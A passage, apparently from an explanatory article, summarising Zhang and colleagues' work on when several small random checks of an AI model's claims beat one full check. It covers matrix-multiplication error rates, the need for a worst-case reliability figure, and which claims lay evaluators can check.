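Zhang and colleagues also work out when several small checks are better than one large one. Their example is a claim about the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. A person could redo the whole multiplication, which would expose any error if done correctly, or use a quicker random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. They assume that a person with a fixed amount of effort would complete the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time. The risk of accepting a false claim is then up to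 6.2%, compared with 3.3% for five quick tests.

This result depends on how hard the full multiplication is. If it were half as demanding on the paper's scale, a person's risk of error would fall to 3.4%, which also meets the 5% target, so splitting the work would have no clear advantage. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has yet tested the method on people.

A trustworthy value for c may be hard to find. The guarantee requires a minimum that holds for every check, even if the model presents accurate information confusingly, so an average from earlier participants is not enough. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised some wrong assertions far more often than others, so their average would greatly overstate how well people handle the hardest ones.

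The method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false and checks that a person can carry out. This rules out matters of taste, contested judgements, and questions about how a program behaves on every possible input. Comparing a quotation with its source is a suitable check for a lay evaluator, but deciding whether the quotation supports the conclusion usually isn't.
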